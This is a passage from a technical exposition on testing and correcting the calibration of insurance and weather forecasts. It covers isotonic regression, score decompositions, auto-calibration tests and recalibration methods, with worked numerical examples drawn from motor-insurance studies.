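The method is weak at the ends of the curve. If the policy with the lowest premium has no claims, no merger can raise its fitted cost above zero. Wüthrich therefore recommends merging the lowest groups together and the highest groups together. When outcomes are very noisy, the algorithm may also merge so many cases that only a few wide steps remain.

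### When the true curve falls

Gneiting and Resin consider the monotonicity assumption natural and note that practitioners tend to dismiss falling curves as artefacts. This is often correct, since a model with any skill should not systematically give higher forecasts to cases with lower outcomes. But the artificial insurance portfolio violates the assumption. The true cost is about 1,042 just below a premium of 1,000 and about 975 just above it. Isotonic regression can't reproduce this drop, so its fitted curve is flat across the middle.

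A flat stretch still departs from the diagonal, so the diagram shows miscalibration, but it can't distinguish forecasts that rank cases wrongly from forecasts that don't rank them at all. For the reversed rain forecasts, the true curve falls from 80% at a forecast of 20% to 20% at a forecast of 80%. This forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones and has only swapped the two probabilities, but the isotonic estimate is 50% at both forecasts, the same as it would be for a forecaster who knew nothing.

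### Consistency bands

Even a calibrated forecast produces an estimated curve that strays from the diagonal by chance. A consistency band shows how far it would typically stray. For a point forecast of a mean, Gneiting and Resin construct the band by simulation:

1. Calculate the error Y − X for each case and subtract the average error, so that the errors average zero.
2. Keep the forecasts, and create artificial outcomes by adding a randomly drawn error to each.
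3. Fit an isotonic curve to the artificial data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and, at each forecast value, mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the curves.

The artificial outcomes are generated as if the forecast were calibrated, so the band lies around the diagonal. If the real curve is well outside the band, chance is a poor explanation. But the 90% applies to each forecast value separately, so a calibrated forecast's curve can leave the band somewhere more than 10% of the time. The next section covers formal tests and calibration bands that deal with this problem.

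Gneiting and Resin call their procedure crude because it assumes that the size of the errors doesn't depend on the forecast. In insurance, the costs of high-risk policies usually vary more, so mixing all errors together makes the band too wide at low premiums and too narrow at high ones. Yes/no outcomes don't require this assumption, since the forecast x gives the distribution of the artificial outcome, which is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise.

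### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A diagram shows where the errors are, but comparing models also requires a number. In 1973, Allan Murphy published a three-part version of Sanders's decomposition of the Brier score. Murphy's version extends to every Bregman loss L.

The derivation uses the earlier result that the loss of any forecast based on some information equals its distance from the conditional mean plus the loss of the conditional mean. If the only information is X, the conditional mean is m(X), and so

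E[L(X, Y)] = E[L(X, m(X))] + E[L(m(X), Y)].

The same result applies to a constant forecast of the overall mean μ = E[Y]:

E[L(μ, Y)] = E[L(μ, m(X))] + E[L(m(X), Y)].

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the term they share:

E[L(X, Y)] = E[L(X, m(X))] − E[L(μ, m(X))] + E[L(μ, Y)].

The three terms on the right are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For squared error, they are

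E[(Y − X)²] = E[(X − m(X))²] − Var(m(X)) + Var(Y).

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the recalibration curve and the diagonal, with each forecast value weighted by how often it occurs. Discrimination, which meteorologists often call resolution, is the variance of the average outcomes across forecast values. It measures how well the forecast separates cases with high and low means. Uncertainty is the loss of the constant forecast and is the same for all forecasters of the same outcome.

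Suppose again that each policy in Gatti's example costs either nothing or twice its type's mean, so the costs have a variance of 47. For the premiums (3, 6, 8), miscalibration is ½ · 1² + ¼ · 0² + ¼ · 2² = 1.5. Each type has its own premium, so the recalibrated values are the true means 2, 6 and 10, which have a variance of 11.

| Premiums for A, B and C | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean squared error |
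|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 8 | 1.5 | 11 | 47 | 37.5 |
| 2, 8, 8 | 0 | 9 | 47 | 38 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 0 | 11 | 47 | 36 |

An auto-calibrated forecast can be less accurate than a miscalibrated one. The miscalibrated premiums (3, 6, 8) have a squared error 0.5 lower than the auto-calibrated premiums (2, 8, 8). Distinguishing all three types lowers their error by 2, while their wrong price levels raise it by only 1.5.

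The Poisson deviance reverses this ranking. It is 0.30 higher for the premiums (3, 6, 8) than for the true means, but only 0.25 higher for (2, 8, 8). It penalizes errors on small amounts more heavily, so charging type A a premium of 3 instead of 2 counts for more.

For squared error, miscalibration splits further into the squared overall bias and a remainder that adding a constant to all forecasts can't remove. The premiums (3, 6, 8) have the right average, so their miscalibration of 1.5 consists entirely of the remainder. Raising each premium by 1 would add a squared bias of 1 and bring miscalibration to 2.5. Gneiting and Resin also suggest taking the square root of miscalibration, which puts it in the same unit as the outcome. For the original premiums, the square root is about 1.2.

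The skill score combines the three terms:

(discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty.

It is the share of the constant forecast's loss that the model removes, about 20% for (3, 6, 8) and 19% for (2, 8, 8). For least-squares regression with an intercept, evaluated on its own training data, it equals R². On new data it can be negative, as Gneiting and Resin found for the Bank of England's forecasts of the probability that inflation would be at most 2%. As the horizon lengthened, miscalibration generally rose and discrimination fell, and from four quarters ahead the forecasts did worse than a constant forecast.

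They also analysed forecasts from Tredennick and colleagues (2021) of the log-transformed size of butterfly populations. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting, had a mean squared error of 0.224, compared with 0.262 for a simple null model. The reliability diagrams showed no sign of miscalibration for either model, and according to the decomposition, the improvement came from much better discrimination.

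### Why estimates of miscalibration are biased

The true curve m(x) is unknown in real data, so analysts estimate it, and chance errors in the estimate look like miscalibration. Suppose the forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in the binning example were perfectly calibrated. With 100 cases each, the event rates would still differ from the forecasts, with an expected average squared difference of 0.00175 rather than zero. The actual data give 0.0036, so chance alone would produce about half of the apparent miscalibration.

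Estimated discrimination is also too high, because the same chance errors spread out the event rates. The two biases grow as the groups get smaller, but they cancel in the total, so the average loss remains unbiased. If every case has its own forecast and the analyst does no pooling, the estimated curve passes through every outcome, and the whole loss counts as miscalibration. Wide bins can cause the opposite bias by hiding real errors, as in the two-bin diagram.

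Isotonic regression avoids the extremes, and it guarantees that estimated miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, which other methods may not. But two formulas that agree for the true curve give different answers for the isotonic estimate:

- the distance formula averages the loss between each forecast and its fitted value;
- the improvement formula subtracts the average loss of the fitted values from that of the forecasts.

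If the four cases with outcomes 1, 3, 2 and 6 had forecasts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the distance formula would give 1.125 under squared error and the improvement formula 1.375. The improvement formula's result is never lower, because wherever the algorithm merges cases, the forecasts rise in places where the outcomes fall, and only this formula includes the extra loss.

Wüthrich compared the distance and improvement formulas with a benchmark from the artificial portfolio, where the true curve is known. Using the gamma deviance, a loss suited to claim sizes, the benchmark was 1.2274 thousandths, while the distance formula gave 0.9934 and the improvement formula 1.2591. Wüthrich attributes the low figure to the crude isotonic fit, which tends to stay too close to the premiums, and the high figure to fitting and evaluating the curve on the same claims. The benchmark is also affected by chance because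 it uses the simulated claims. The formulas behind the simulation imply a miscalibration of about 1.07 thousandths.

The true value does not always lie between the two estimates, a question Wüthrich leaves open. A perfectly calibrated forecast has a true miscalibration of zero, but both estimates will nearly always be positive. Using separate data to fit the curve would reduce the bias but leave fewer cases for each step.

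### Two models for French motor claims

Wüthrich also applied the decomposition to real claim frequencies, using a neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on 610,206 French motor policies and tested on another 67,801. The table gives the results in hundredths of the Poisson deviance.

| | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 44.615 | 44.372 |
| Miscalibration, distance formula | 0.063 | 0.059 |
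| Miscalibration, improvement formula | 0.180 | 0.168 |
| Discrimination, distance formula | 3.415 | 3.654 |
| Discrimination, improvement formula | 3.532 | 3.763 |
| Uncertainty | 47.967 | 47.967 |

The boosted trees have the lower loss by 0.243, with a standard deviation of 0.057 when Wüthrich repeatedly resampled the test policies. At least 0.231 of this advantage comes from discrimination, whichever formula one uses. Uncertainty is by far the largest component, and even the better model removes only 7.5% of the constant forecast's loss, because whether a particular driver has an accident in a given year is mostly luck.

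The estimates of miscalibration are much less certain, since the two formulas give results that differ by a factor of almost three. The estimates slightly favour the boosted trees, but a lift chart with 20 groups slightly favoured the neural network, because the errors of the boosted trees seemed to go in the same direction from group 9 to group 14. The difference is too small to justify choosing one model over the other. The estimates also can't be used to establish whether either model is miscalibrated, because they would have been positive even if the premiums were perfectly calibrated.

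## Testing for auto-calibration

Estimates of miscalibration are nearly always positive, even for a perfectly calibrated forecast, so an analyst needs a formal test to judge whether an apparent error is more than chance. The null hypothesis is that the forecast is auto-calibrated. In the weighted form of the condition, this means

E[(Y − X) h(X)] = 0

for every function h. A finite sample can check only some of these equations, and the choice of h determines which errors a test can detect. The probability that a test detects a given error is its power against that error.

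### Weights fixed in advance

Economists usually use the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression described earlier, which checks only the weights h(X) = 1 and h(X) = X. Suppose forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and have average outcomes of 1.3, 1.4 and 3.3. The errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3 cancel under both weights, so the regression line has intercept 0 and slope 1, and the test can't detect the errors even with a larger sample. With squared forecasts as weights, the sum is 0.3 − 2.4 + 2.7 = 0.6, so a test that also used h(X) = X² could detect them.

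The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, published in 1980 for yes/no outcomes, uses functions h that each pick out one bin of forecasts. For each bin, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected number of events, then divides by the variance that the number of events would have if the forecasts were right. On new data, the sum over all bins approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin.

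The result depends on the bins, as a reliability diagram does. In the earlier binning example, a forecaster gave probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to 100 cases each, and the event occurred in 16, 14, 36 and 34 of them, respectively.

| Bins | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% with 20%, 30% with 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 10%, 20% with 30%, 40% | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| Four separate bins | 9.5 | 0.05 |

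Fissler and colleagues allow any finite list of functions h and check them jointly with a Wald test. The test computes the average of (Y − X)h(X) for each function and measures how far these averages are from zero, given their standard errors and correlations. Each added function can reveal further errors in the forecast, but in a finite sample it also adds estimation error.

Testing extra conditions can greatly reduce power. Suppose one condition fails by three standard errors. A test of that condition alone, at the 5% level, detects the failure 85% of the time. If the analyst adds nine conditions that all hold, and whose averages are uncorrelated with that of the first, the power falls to 49%. An analyst who knows what kind of error to expect should therefore test for little else, but analysts usually don't know this in advance.

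### Cumulative errors

Denuit, Huyghe, Trufin and Verdebout proposed a test in 2024 that covers every possible error. It uses the fact that a forecast is auto-calibrated if and only if

E[Y · 1{X ≤ t}] = E[X · 1{X ≤ t}] for every t.

The analyst sorts the cases from lowest to highest forecast and keeps a running total of the errors Y − X. If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the running total should stay close to zero. The test statistic is the running total's largest distance from zero.

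Two curves can show the same comparison. The concentration curve shows the share of total outcomes that comes from the cases with the lowest 10%, 20% and so on of forecasts, and the Lorenz curve shows the same cases' share of total forecasts. The curves coincide if the forecast is auto-calibrated, but they can also coincide when it isn't, because doubling every forecast leaves all the shares unchanged. In *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions*, Wüthrich (2024) therefore prefers to compare the totals themselves, and Gatti also describes the test in this form.

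The distribution of the largest gap under the null hypothesis has no explicit formula, so Denuit and the other authors simulate the critical values. Wüthrich simplifies the problem by assuming that the forecast takes only finitely many values, as in a price list with fixed classes. Let S be the sum of the errors at one forecast value, divided by the total number of cases n. In large samples, the values of √n · S for the different forecasts are approximately independent and normal with mean zero. Their variances are pτ², where p is the share of cases with that forecast and τ² is the variance of their outcomes. This leads to three tests:

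- The largest error. Divide each S by its standard deviation and take the largest absolute value. The critical value at the 5% level is 1.96 for one forecast value and 2.63 for six.
- The largest cumulative error. The running total behaves like a random walk whose step sizes depend only on p and τ², so its critical value is easy to simulate.
- The sum of squared errors. Wüthrich gives more weight to low forecasts. Without these weights, and with each S divided by its standard deviation, the sum has a chi-squared distribution.

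The first two tests detect different kinds of error. Suppose each of the forecasts 1, 2 and 3 is made in 100 cases, and the outcomes in each group have a standard deviation of 2. Each group average then has a standard error of 0.2. The table gives the p-values if the observed errors are exactly as stated.

| Errors at forecasts 1, 2 and 3 | Test of the largest error | Test of the largest cumulative error |
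|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the errors alternate and mostly cancel in the running total. In the second row, no single error stands out, but the errors add up. With enough data, the cumulative test would also detect the alternating errors, because their running total is nonzero at some points.

Wüthrich checked the normal approximation on 10,000 simulated samples of 1,000 cases each. The forecasts took six values from 10 to 15, and the outcomes had gamma distributions with those means. The simulated variances differed from the theoretical ones by at most 0.02. The letter leaves open how powerful the tests are and how to extend them to forecasts with a continuous range of values.

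### Calibration bands

A model for the distribution of the outcomes allows tests that are valid for samples of any size. Delong and colleagues use such a model to build a calibration band, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for every true mean. With a probability of at least 95%, all the bounds hold at once. The test rejects calibration if any forecast lies outside the band. The consistency bands described earlier do not have this joint guarantee.

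The band requires independent outcomes with a known type of distribution from the exponential dispersion family, which includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions. The analyst also has to know the dispersion parameter, which scales the variance, and the correct ranking of the true means. In practice, the analyst takes the ranking from the forecast.

The construction has four steps:

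1. Sort the cases from lowest to highest forecast.
2. For every run of neighbouring cases, calculate the average outcome. Since the true means rise along the run, this average gives an upper bound for the mean of the run's first case and a lower bound for the mean of its last case.
3. For each case, take the lowest upper bound from all runs that start at that case or later, and the highest lower bound from all runs that end at that case or earlier.
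4. Divide the permitted error probability of 5% equally among all the bounds, so that the chance of even one being wrong is at most 5%.

In the example with alternating errors, the three groups form six runs with 12 bounds, so each bound may fail with a probability of 0.4%. For normal outcomes, this puts each bound 2.64 standard errors from the run's average. The group with forecast 2 has an average outcome of 1.4, which gives an upper bound of about 1.93. The test rejects calibration because the forecast is above this bound.

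The last step makes the band wide when there are many cases. A thousand separate cases have 500,500 runs, so each bound must be about 5.3 standard errors from its average. Delong and colleagues measured this effect using Wüthrich's example, which has six forecast values and 1,000 gamma-distributed outcomes. They added a constant to either all the outcomes or only those at one forecast value, and counted how often the test rejected auto-calibration in 1,000 simulations. They did this both with all cases treated separately and with cases that had the same forecast combined first.

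| Change in the outcomes | Rejections, separate cases | Rejections, six groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| +0.5 everywhere | 29.1% | 99.5% |
| +0.5 at forecast 10 | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| +0.5 at forecast 13 | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| +0.5 at forecast 15 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| +1 at forecast 15 | 27.0% | 91.7% |

The band is a very weak test when the cases are kept separate. A shift of 0.5 everywhere is almost eight standard errors of the overall average, so simply comparing the average forecast with the average outcome would detect it almost every time. Grouping helps a lot because it leaves only 21 runs. But when the forecasts in a group differ, the method assumes that their true means are roughly equal, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds exactly.

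Delong and colleagues recommend grouping for large datasets. They fitted a Poisson model to 678,007 French motor policies, using facts about the driver but not the car, and sorted the policies into 5,000 groups with about 71 to 73 years of exposure each. A few forecasts lay outside the band, so the test rejected calibration. The rejection is credible because they tested the model on the same policies they had fitted it to, which normally makes a model look better calibrated than it is.

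### Universal inference

Another test based on a model for the outcomes uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability (or density) of the observed outcomes under recalibrated forecasts divided by their probability (or density) under the original ones. Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, show that twice the logarithm of this ratio is proportional to the miscalibration term in the score decomposition, calculated with the improvement formula. But that term is hard to use as a test, because recalibration by isotonic regression is so flexible that the usual chi-squared critical values don't apply.

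Universal inference, which Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the problem by splitting the test data:

1. Divide the cases at random into two parts, for example two halves.
2. Fit an isotonic regression of outcomes on forecasts in one part.
3. In the other part, calculate the likelihood ratio of the isotonic estimates to the original forecasts.
4. Repeat with new random splits and average the ratios.
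5. Reject calibration at the 5% level if the average is at least 1/0.05 = 20.

The threshold of 20 works for every sample size. Suppose the forecast probability of an event is 30% and the isotonic estimate is 40%. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.4/0.3, and if it doesn't, the ratio is 0.6/0.7. When the forecast is right, the expected ratio is

0.3 · (0.4/0.3) + 0.7 · (0.6/0.7) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

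For independent cases, the product of the ratios also has an expected value of 1, and so does the average of such products over several splits. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of 1 has a probability of at most 1/20 of reaching 20. Splitting the data is essential because the isotonic estimate must not depend on the outcomes in the ratio.

If the true probability is 40%, the ratio typically reaches 20 after about 133 cases. If it is 33%, the forecast of 30% is still wrong, but the isotonic estimate of 40% is further off, and the ratio shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Delong and Wüthrich therefore propose a variant that also tries estimates between the original forecast and the isotonic one and averages the resulting ratios. This keeps the guarantee and may help in small samples, where isotonic estimates are unreliable. They report high power for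 medium and large errors in medium and large samples.

Like calibration bands, the test requires a known type of distribution and a known dispersion parameter, though an appendix extends it to an estimated dispersion. It also assumes that the true mean given all features is a strictly increasing function of the forecast, which makes auto-calibration equivalent to strong calibration. Delong and Wüthrich concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

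If this condition fails, the test may reject an auto-calibrated forecast too often. Suppose types B and C in Gatti's example have Poisson claim counts with means of 6 and 10, and a model forecasts 8 for both. The forecast is auto-calibrated, but the counts vary more than Poisson counts with mean 8 would. If the isotonic estimate is 8.8, the expected ratio is 1.02 per policy instead of 1, and about 7.3 after 100 policies. Markov's inequality then no longer limits false rejections to 5%. This problem doesn't arise for yes/no outcomes, because the forecast probability determines the whole distribution. For such outcomes, Alexander Henzi and colleagues proved that this limit holds for auto-calibration itself.

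### Learning where the errors are

Gatti returns to a single function h but uses part of the data to choose it. The method divides the data into three parts, which can be called the learning, search and test sets:

1. Fit the model under examination on the learning set.
2. Fit a benchmark model with boosted trees on the learning and search sets together.
3. Average the benchmark's forecasts among cases with the same original forecast x, and interpolate between neighbouring values of x.
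4. Set h(x) = 1 if this average is above x, which suggests that the forecast is too low, and h(x) = −1 if it is below x. (In the rare case of a tie, h is 0.01.)
5. On the test set, calculate the average of (Y − X)h(X) and divide it by its standard error. Reject auto-calibration at the 5% level if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the benchmark's signs are correct, errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. In the example with errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, the weighted errors are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.4. With 300 test cases, that average is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.0005. The chi-squared test on all three groups would give a p-value of 0.004. This comparison somewhat overstates the learned test's advantage because it ignores the extra data needed to find the signs.

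A poor benchmark doesn't invalidate the test, because h is a fixed function once the search is over, and under auto-calibration the weighted errors in the test set have mean zero whatever h is. But if the benchmark gets the signs wrong, the errors may cancel again, and more test data won't reveal them. The cumulative test, by contrast, will detect any error given enough test data.

### The Swiss motor portfolio

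Gatti compared the boosting test with the cumulative test on an artificial portfolio of 500,000 Swiss motor policies, modelled on real French data. The outcome is the number of claims per year. Because the data are artificial, each policy's true claim frequency is known, and it ranges from 0.004 to 1.396. More than 475,000 policies have no claim. Both tests weight errors by exposure.

There were eight sets of forecasts: the true means, a constant equal to the average frequency in the learning set, and the forecasts of six fitted models. The models were a GLM, an additive model with smooth curves, two neural networks and two boosted-tree models. Gatti stopped training one network and one tree model early to prevent overfitting, and deliberately overfitted the other network and tree model.

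The learning set contained 60% of the policies, and the search and test sets contained 20% each. The cumulative test does not require a search set, so Gatti ran it on the search and test sets combined. Gatti then kept the fitted models, simulated new claims for the policies outside the learning set 100 times, and counted how often each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Forecasts | p-value, cumulative test | p-value, boosting test | Rejections in 100, cumulative | Rejections in 100, boosting |
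|---|---|---|---|---|
| True means | 0.59 | 0.93 | 7 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.21 | 25 | 4 |
| GLM | 0.47 | 4 · 10⁻³³ | 29 | 100 |
| Additive model | 0.06 | 1 · 10⁻¹⁴ | 78 | 100 |
| Network, stopped early | below 0.002 | 1 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 28 | 100 |
| Network, overfitted | below 0.002 | 1 · 10⁻³³ | 100 | 100 |
| Trees, stopped early | 0.24 | 2 · 10⁻¹¹ | 100 | 100 |
| Trees, overfitted | below 0.002 | 7 · 10⁻²⁵ | 100 | 100 |

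The tests differ most on the GLM. The cumulative test found no evidence against auto-calibration, while the boosting test clearly rejected it with only half as many policies. According to Gatti, this is because the cumulative test considers the whole range of forecasts at once, while the boosting test focuses on where errors are likely. Calibration bands did even worse, rejecting strong calibration, which the GLM also fails, in only one of the 100 simulations.

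The cumulative test had higher power only for the constant forecast. That forecast is estimated from about 15,600 claims in the learning set, so it is typically off by about 0.8% and is not exactly auto-calibrated. Most of the 25 rejections are therefore correct detections of a very small error. When every case has the same forecast, there is nothing to learn about where the errors are, and the cumulative test benefits from its larger sample.

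The cumulative test rejected the trees that stopped early in all 100 simulations, so its p-value of 0.24 for them on the original data is puzzling. A plot with ten groups also showed no clear errors for this model. Gatti suggests that the errors may lie within the groups, where a plot of averages would hide them.

With 80% of the policies in the learning set and 10% in each of the other two sets, the boosting test still rejected the GLM every time, but it rejected the trees that stopped early in only 80 of 100 simulations. The larger learning set improved the models but left less data for the test, which weakened it. Gatti also mixed the GLM's forecasts with the true means in different proportions. Rejections became more frequent as the GLM's share rose, and forecasts close to the true means often passed.

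On 678,007 real French policies, again split 60/20/20, the boosting test rejected all six fitted models and the cumulative test rejected three. This supports ranking the boosting test above the cumulative test for motor insurance, but the Swiss data were made to resemble the French data, so the two experiments are not independent evidence. Gatti doesn't claim that the boosting test is always more powerful.

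### When a test does not reject

The GLM's p-value of 0.47 does not establish that the model is calibrated, because a test can miss a substantial error. Suppose an insurer expects 0.1 claims per year from each of 1,000 policies in a price cohort. If that is right, the number of claims in a year has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so a test at the 5% level rejects if there are fewer than about 80 claims or more than about 120. If the true mean is 115, the price is 13% too low, but the test detects this only about one year in three.

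An insurer that wants positive evidence of calibration can choose the largest error it would tolerate, ε, and use a reversed test from Delong and colleagues. The null hypothesis is that practically every forecast is wrong by more than ε. The test rejects it if, for some group of cases, the whole calibration band lies within ε of the forecast. Rejection shows only that some forecasts are accurate. But the band covers all true means at once, so if it lies within ε of the forecast everywhere, the insurer can be 95% confident that no forecast is off by more than ε. This takes a lot of data because the bands are wide.

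Very large samples create the opposite problem. Suppose the insurer has 10 million policies with an expected frequency of 0.1, and the true frequency is 1% higher. It expects 1,000,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and gets around 1,010,000. The p-value is about 10⁻²³, but the price is only about 1% too low. The p-values in the Swiss experiment, like those for the HAR forecasts, don't measure the size of the errors. To measure that size, the insurer needs the recalibration curve or the miscalibration term, and it must then decide whether the error is large enough to matter.

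### Dependent cases

The tests above assume independent cases, which is often wrong for forecasts made over time. In the earlier example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, and a constant forecast of 50% is auto-calibrated. But wet and dry days come in long spells, so the standard error of the average error over a long record is twice what it would be if the days were independent. A test that ignores this rejects the forecast about 33% of the time instead of 5%.

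Economists usually deal with correlation between nearby dates in the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression by using standard errors that allow for it. In tests that split the data, assigning days to the two parts at random puts neighbouring days with similar weather in both, so the parts are no longer independent. Using separate periods with a gap between them is safer. Insurance claims can also be dependent within a single year, for example if one hailstorm damages thousands of cars.

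### Separate data for fitting and testing

A model can pass a calibration test on its own training data by construction. For example, least squares regression with an intercept always produces a Mincer–Zarnowitz line with intercept 0 and slope 1 on these data, so that test would never reject the model.

A flexible model can even fit its learning data better than the true means do. On the learning set of the Swiss portfolio, the overfitted trees had a Poisson deviance of 26.85 (in hundredths), against 27.78 for the true means. On the test set, the trees had the higher deviance, 27.78 against 27.33. They had adapted to chance variation in the learning set, so errors calculated on that set would have been misleading.

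The same problem arises if the analyst uses the test data to choose h. Suppose a forecast is perfectly calibrated, and the analyst looks at 20 groups of cases and tests only the group with the largest standardised error, at the 5% level. The test will reject 64% of the time. Gatti's search set prevents this, as does the data split in universal inference.

Splitting leaves fewer cases for the test, which must exclude every case used to fit the model or to search for errors. The result also depends on the random split, so two analysts with the same data and model can reach different conclusions. Averaging over many splits reduces this dependence in universal inference, where the average ratio still has an expected value of 1. The p-values from repeated runs of Gatti's test can't simply be averaged, because the average of valid p-values is not generally a valid p-value.

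## Correcting a forecast that is not auto-calibrated

A forecaster whose forecasts fail a calibration test can keep the existing model and replace each forecast x with m(x), the average outcome among cases with that forecast.

### Why the correction works

The corrected forecast m(X) is auto-calibrated whatever the original forecast was. Since m(X) is a function of X, the tower property gives

E[Y | m(X)] = E[E[Y | X] | m(X)] = E[m(X) | m(X)] = m(X).

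Charpentier and colleagues proposed this "balance correction" for insurance premiums in 2021. Their proof assumed that m rises continuously with the premium, but the argument above works for any m. Denuit and colleagues credit Wüthrich with dropping the assumption in 2023.

The correction also never raises the expected value of any Bregman loss L. It removes the nonnegative miscalibration term E[L(X, m(X))] from the score decomposition and leaves the other terms unchanged. The premiums from the earlier Poisson model are 25, 75 and 225 for drivers whose average costs are 40, 60 and 240, respectively. Each premium is off by 15, so the correction lowers the mean squared error by 15² = 225.

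A simpler correction is to multiply all forecasts by E[Y]/E[X], so that total premiums match total expected claims. This would change nothing for these drivers, because their premiums and costs both average 100. A single factor can also work poorly when the overall average is wrong. Charpentier and colleagues fitted boosted trees to French motor claims. The average forecast was 0.082 claims per year, which their local correction raised to 0.104. The 10% quantile of the forecasts stayed at 0.050, while the 90% quantile rose from 0.124 to 0.175. Using a single factor to reach the same average would have given quantiles of 0.063 and 0.157, charging safe drivers more and risky drivers less than under the local correction.

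The correction can merge different forecasts into one value, but it can't separate cases that have the same forecast. If premiums of 300 and 400 both have an average cost of 350, both become 350. Gatti's premiums of 2, 8 and 8 for types A, B and C stay as they are, because B and C have the same premium and no function of the premium can separate them. A forecast that separates cases but ranks them wrongly is easier to repair. For the reversed rain forecasts, m turns 80% into 20% and 20% into 80%, and the Brier score falls from 0.52 to 0.16.

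Denuit and colleagues point out that merging forecasts can destroy information that would have been useful in combination with another feature. Suppose a portfolio has equal numbers of new and old cars, and half of each group has a premium of 300 and half a premium of 400. New cars cost the same as their premium on average, but old cars cost 400 at a premium of 300 and 300 at a premium of 400. Correcting by premium alone gives every car a premium of 350. A later correction by age of car changes nothing, because new and old cars both cost 350 on average. Correcting by premium and age together would have recovered the average cost of all four groups.

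### Isotonic recalibration

In practice the forecaster has to estimate m. Wüthrich and Ziegel use isotonic regression, which needs only the original forecasts, the outcomes and the exposures:

1. Fit any model and sort the cases by its forecasts.
2. Run the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring cases into blocks, and give every case its block's exposure-weighted average outcome.
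3. Give a new case the value of the block that contains its original forecast. If the forecast lies between two blocks, use the average of their values.

The corrected forecasts are auto-calibrated in the fitting sample. The averages rise from each block to the next, so all cases with the same corrected forecast belong to one block, and that forecast is their average outcome. Total premiums therefore equal total claims in that sample. As in a reliability diagram, the analyst does not have to choose a window or number of bins.

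Isotonic regression relies on the original forecast to rank the cases correctly. In a simulation by Charpentier and colleagues, the expected number of claims falls from 8 to 3 as a feature rises from 0 to 5, then climbs to 13 as the feature rises to 10. All values of the feature are equally likely. Forecasts from a Poisson GLM with a logarithmic link can't fall and then rise, so here they rise throughout. The exact correction m would recover the true means, because each value of the feature has its own forecast. But isotonic regression, even with unlimited data, would give the lowest 61% of forecasts the same value of about 5.2, although the true means in that group range from 3 to 8. The corrected forecast is still auto-calibrated, since 5.2 is the group's average, but it no longer distinguishes these cases.

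### Noise and the number of prices

Isotonic recalibration usually leaves far fewer different prices than the original model had. Wüthrich and Ziegel prove that noise reduces their number. They assume that

Yᵢ = μᵢ + σεᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

where the true means μᵢ are in increasing order, the εᵢ are random noise and σ sets the scale of the noise. Let K be the number of different values after isotonic regression. The theorem states that E[K] never rises as σ grows, and that it strictly falls if the noise can take any combination of values.

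The proof follows the algorithm as it merges blocks. Consider two neighbouring blocks, and write μ̄₁ and ε̄₁ for the average mean and average noise in the lower block, and μ̄₂ and ε̄₂ for those in the higher one. The algorithm merges the blocks if the lower one has the higher average outcome, which means that

σ(ε̄₁ − ε̄₂) > μ̄₂ − μ̄₁.

The true means are in order, so the right-hand side can't be negative. If the inequality holds for some σ, it also holds for every larger σ with the same εᵢ. Raising σ therefore never undoes a merger, so K can't rise for any draw of the noise, and its expectation can't rise either.

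If two cases have means that differ by 1 and independent standard normal noise terms, their values stay separate with probability Φ(1/(σ√2)). This probability is 76% for σ = 1 and 53% for σ = 10, so E[K] falls from 1.76 to 1.53. In Wüthrich and Ziegel's illustration with 100 observations, K falls from 46 to 13 when σ rises from 2 to 20 with the same εᵢ.

Insurance data are very noisy, since only 5% to 10% of drivers have a claim in a typical year. Wüthrich and Ziegel regard the small number of prices as an advantage, because a list of twenty prices is easier to inspect than a neural network. The theorem applies to claim counts only by analogy, because the noise in a Poisson count depends on its mean, so one can't increase the noise without changing the mean.

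### Local averaging

Charpentier and colleagues estimate m with a moving window. To correct a premium x, they take the policies with the nearest premiums and compute

corrected premium = Σ νᵢVᵢYᵢ / Σ νᵢVᵢ,

where νᵢ is a weight that may depend on how far policy i's premium is from x. They recommend equal weights within the window. The corrected premium is then the total claims of these policies divided by their total exposure, which an insurer can explain to its customers. In statistical terms, this is a GLM that contains only an intercept and that the analyst fits again at every premium.

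The main choice is the window size. The software's default is 70% of all policies, but Charpentier and colleagues used 5% for most of their results. They also tried sizes from 2.5% to 97.5%, using 60% of the French policies to fit the models, 20% to estimate the correction and 20% to evaluate it. For the boosted trees, small windows gave less overall bias and a lower Poisson loss. For the GLM and an additive model, which already had little bias, window size had no effect on the overall bias.

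Local averaging doesn't require m to rise, so a narrow window could capture the fall from 8 to 3 in the simulation, but narrow windows also fit noise. The corrected French premiums were not in exactly the same order as the original ones, although the rank correlation was 0.99. Wüthrich adds that the standard software chooses windows by number of policies rather than exposure, so some windows contain much less information than others.

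### Binning with a regression tree

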